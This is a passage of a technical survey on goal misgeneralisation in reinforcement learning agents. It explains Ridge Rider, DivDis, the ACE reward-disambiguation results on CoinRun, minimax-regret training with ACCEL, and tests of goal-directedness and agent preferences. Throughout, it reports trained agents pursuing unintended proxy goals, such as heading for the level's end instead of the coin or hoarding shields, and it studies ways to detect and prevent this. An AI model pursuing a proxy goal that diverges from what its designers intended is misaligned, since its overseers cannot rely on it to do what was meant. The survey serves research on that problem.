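$$L(\theta+tv)=L(\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ v\cdot\nabla L(\theta)=0\ \Rightarrow\ Hv=0.$$

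The first step differentiates with respect to $t$. The second differentiates with respect to $\theta$, which is possible because the equation holds at every nearby point. The direction $v$ therefore has zero curvature. Ridge Rider follows only directions with negative curvature, so it doesn't follow $v$. The gradient descent that finishes each path doesn't move along $v$ either.

Suppose an agent's tendency to go right is $ac+be$, where $c$ is 1 if it sees the coin on its right and $e$ is 1 if it sees the end wall there. In training it always sees both or neither, so the loss depends only on $a+b$. Moving weight from the wall to the coin doesn't change the loss, so $a-b$ keeps its starting value throughout training and no ridge leads from one goal to the other.

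A network with two layers can behave differently. Suppose the tendency is $u_1w_1c+u_2w_2e$ and all four parameters start at zero. Changing $w_1$ alone has no effect at that point, because $u_1$ is zero, but it does have an effect at nearby points where $u_1$ is not zero. The argument above therefore doesn't apply. Close to the start, apart from constants, the loss is

$$L=-u_1w_1-u_2w_2.$$

The Hessian has two eigenvalues of −1, one for raising $u_1$ and $w_1$ together and one for raising $u_2$ and $w_2$ together. The first ridge leads to a policy that responds to the coin, and the second leads to one that responds to the wall. The two policies behave identically in training but differ once the coin moves.

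Because the eigenvalues are equal, the software might return a mixture of the two directions instead. If the wall's signal were twice as strong as the coin's, the eigenvalues would be −2 for the wall and −1 for the coin. The ridges would then be distinct, and ordinary gradient descent from a nearby point would usually follow the wall's direction.

The claim that separate ridges can end in different goals is inferred from this small model, and no published experiment appears to have tested it in reinforcement learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents make it more plausible because different runs seem to have relied on different features. However, those runs started from different seeds and did not branch at a saddle. Even if branching produced both policies, their training returns would be equal, and only a new situation would show that their goals differ. In the Colored MNIST experiment,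 Ridge Rider likewise needed two training sets that differed in how reliable colour was.

### Rewarding disagreement in new situations

One remedy is to collect examples from new situations and look for models that disagree about them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers with a method called DivDis. In its example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or the background.

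DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must classify the labelled training images correctly, while its predictions on unlabelled images from the new situation should be independent of the other heads' predictions:

$$\min\ \sum_i \text{error}_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$, and the last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. Suppose cows and camels appear equally often on grass and sand in the new images. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background then agree half the time, and their mutual information is 0. It is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, both for two identical heads and for two heads that always disagree, because in each case one prediction determines the other.

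A person then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which the training backgrounds always matched the type of bird. With two heads and 16 labels, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% together, and picking the better one the same way reached 36.0%. The labels helped little unless the search had already found a model that used the right feature.

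Accuracy depends on how often the misleading feature matches the true label in the unlabelled examples. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis works best when the feature matches in half of them, while D-BAT, a related method that rewards complete disagreement, works best when it never matches. Moving away from the best proportion lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the feature always matches, the unlabelled examples cannot separate the two explanations. Using more than two models brought no meaningful improvement, so adding heads is not a reliable way to find a third explanation.

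Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun by looking for conflicting reward functions. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE used these recordings to produce two reward functions that both fitted the original training. One rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

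This is a clear improvement on 59.13%, although the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary and the results come from the company that developed it, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Unlike the standard agent, this agent also had extra training in levels of the new kind.

Neither method requires anyone to name the misleading feature in advance, but both need examples in which it does not coincide with the intended one. The person's choice can distinguish only between features that occur separately in those examples. If every recorded coin is yellow and round, choosing the coin over the end of the level does not show whether the reward depends on the colour or the shape.

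### Training on levels that separate the goals

If designers can produce levels in which the goals conflict, they can include those levels in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that met such situations too rarely. It earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters were nearly always present, and the agent learned to keep collecting shields even after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met more situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

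*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare levels may have too little influence on training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, an unintended goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return can end with that policy.

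The paper therefore minimises the largest regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level $\ell$ and the return that the policy gets there:

$$\min_\pi\max_\ell\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)\Big].$$

A policy that can see which level it is in can in principle be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case loss is 0. A policy within 0.02 of this minimum loses at most 0.02 in every level, however rare. The proxy policy fails this test if it loses more than 0.02 in even one level.

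The team compared ordinary training with methods that select levels with high estimated regret. This table shows roughly what share of separating levels ordinary training needed to learn the intended goal:

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
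| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the first task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1%. The most advanced of them, ACCEL, also makes random edits to levels with high regret. When the team gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three tasks at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

In practice, the best return is usually unknown. When ACCEL estimated it as the highest return so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. Agents rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated how much better they could do there.

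Designers can use this approach without knowing the proxy, but they need a way to generate levels that separate it from the intended goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. When none of the original levels separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some that did. The guarantee also covers only levels that the simulator can produce. For example, if no level contains a picture of cheese, training does not reward the agent for preferring real cheese to a picture.

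### Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else, or it may simply be failing. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One treats the policy as an agent that seeks some goal $R$, and the other treats it as a device $d$ that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it:

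$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. In a 20 × 20 grid, each possible goal was either to reach a particular square or to reach the marked goal wherever it was. When the marked goal had moved but the trajectories still led to its old position, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. When the trajectories wandered at random until they met a memorised path, the probability was 0.07.

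These trajectories came from scripts rather than trained networks, so the experiment checks the formula more than its practical value. Trajectories that led to the marked goal's new position also scored 0.9999. The test can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour without showing that the goal is the intended one. Comparing the terms for the individual goals can show which goal fits best, but the right one has to be on the list. In complex environments, a useful list is hard to write and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

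Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measure agents' preferences instead of listing their goals. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned one target object, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents had never needed to make these choices in training.

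They gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

No such scores would fit an agent that chose erratically, but scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, even though training had not specified them. They also depended on the order of training. Agents were still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second, and swapping the two stages could change their final preferences considerably when the targets shared a feature.

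*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that consistently fails a behavioural test may lack the ability rather than the goal, and combines such tests with measurements of the network's internal activity. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, the preference scores are useful because they predict choices the team did not use to fit them. However, someone must decide which objects to offer before obtaining these scores.

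### Why a new situation narrows the goals without fixing one

Consider again the rewards that pay $10w$ for the coin and $10(1-w)$ for the end of the level. Suppose each move costs 0.5 and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. In a new level, the coin is four moves to the left and the end is four moves to the right. An agent that maximises its return goes to the coin if

$$10w-2>10(1-w)-2,$$

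which means that $w$ is above 0.5. In another level, the coin is ten moves away and the end is still four. The agent now goes to the coin only if $10w-5>10(1-w)-2$, or $w>0.65$. If it chose the coin in the first level and the end in the second, $w$ lies between 0.5 and 0.65.

More levels could make this interval arbitrarily small, but only for rewards of this form. The agent might instead care about yellow objects, or about coins only when no enemy is near. Testing each possibility requires a level in which it would lead the agent to choose differently, and someone has to think of that level or a generator has to happen to produce it.

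Two agents with the same goal may choose differently in a new situation because they have different beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It then has to treat new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two models of how the disease works can both fit everything the system has observed but imply different treatments for the new patients, even though the desired outcome is the same.

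Observations can still narrow down what such a system will do. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can rule out a decision under every model that fits the data. This condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training. In the medical example, the expected advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, for an outcome of 0 or 1, so even an observer who knows the system's goal cannot rule out either treatment.
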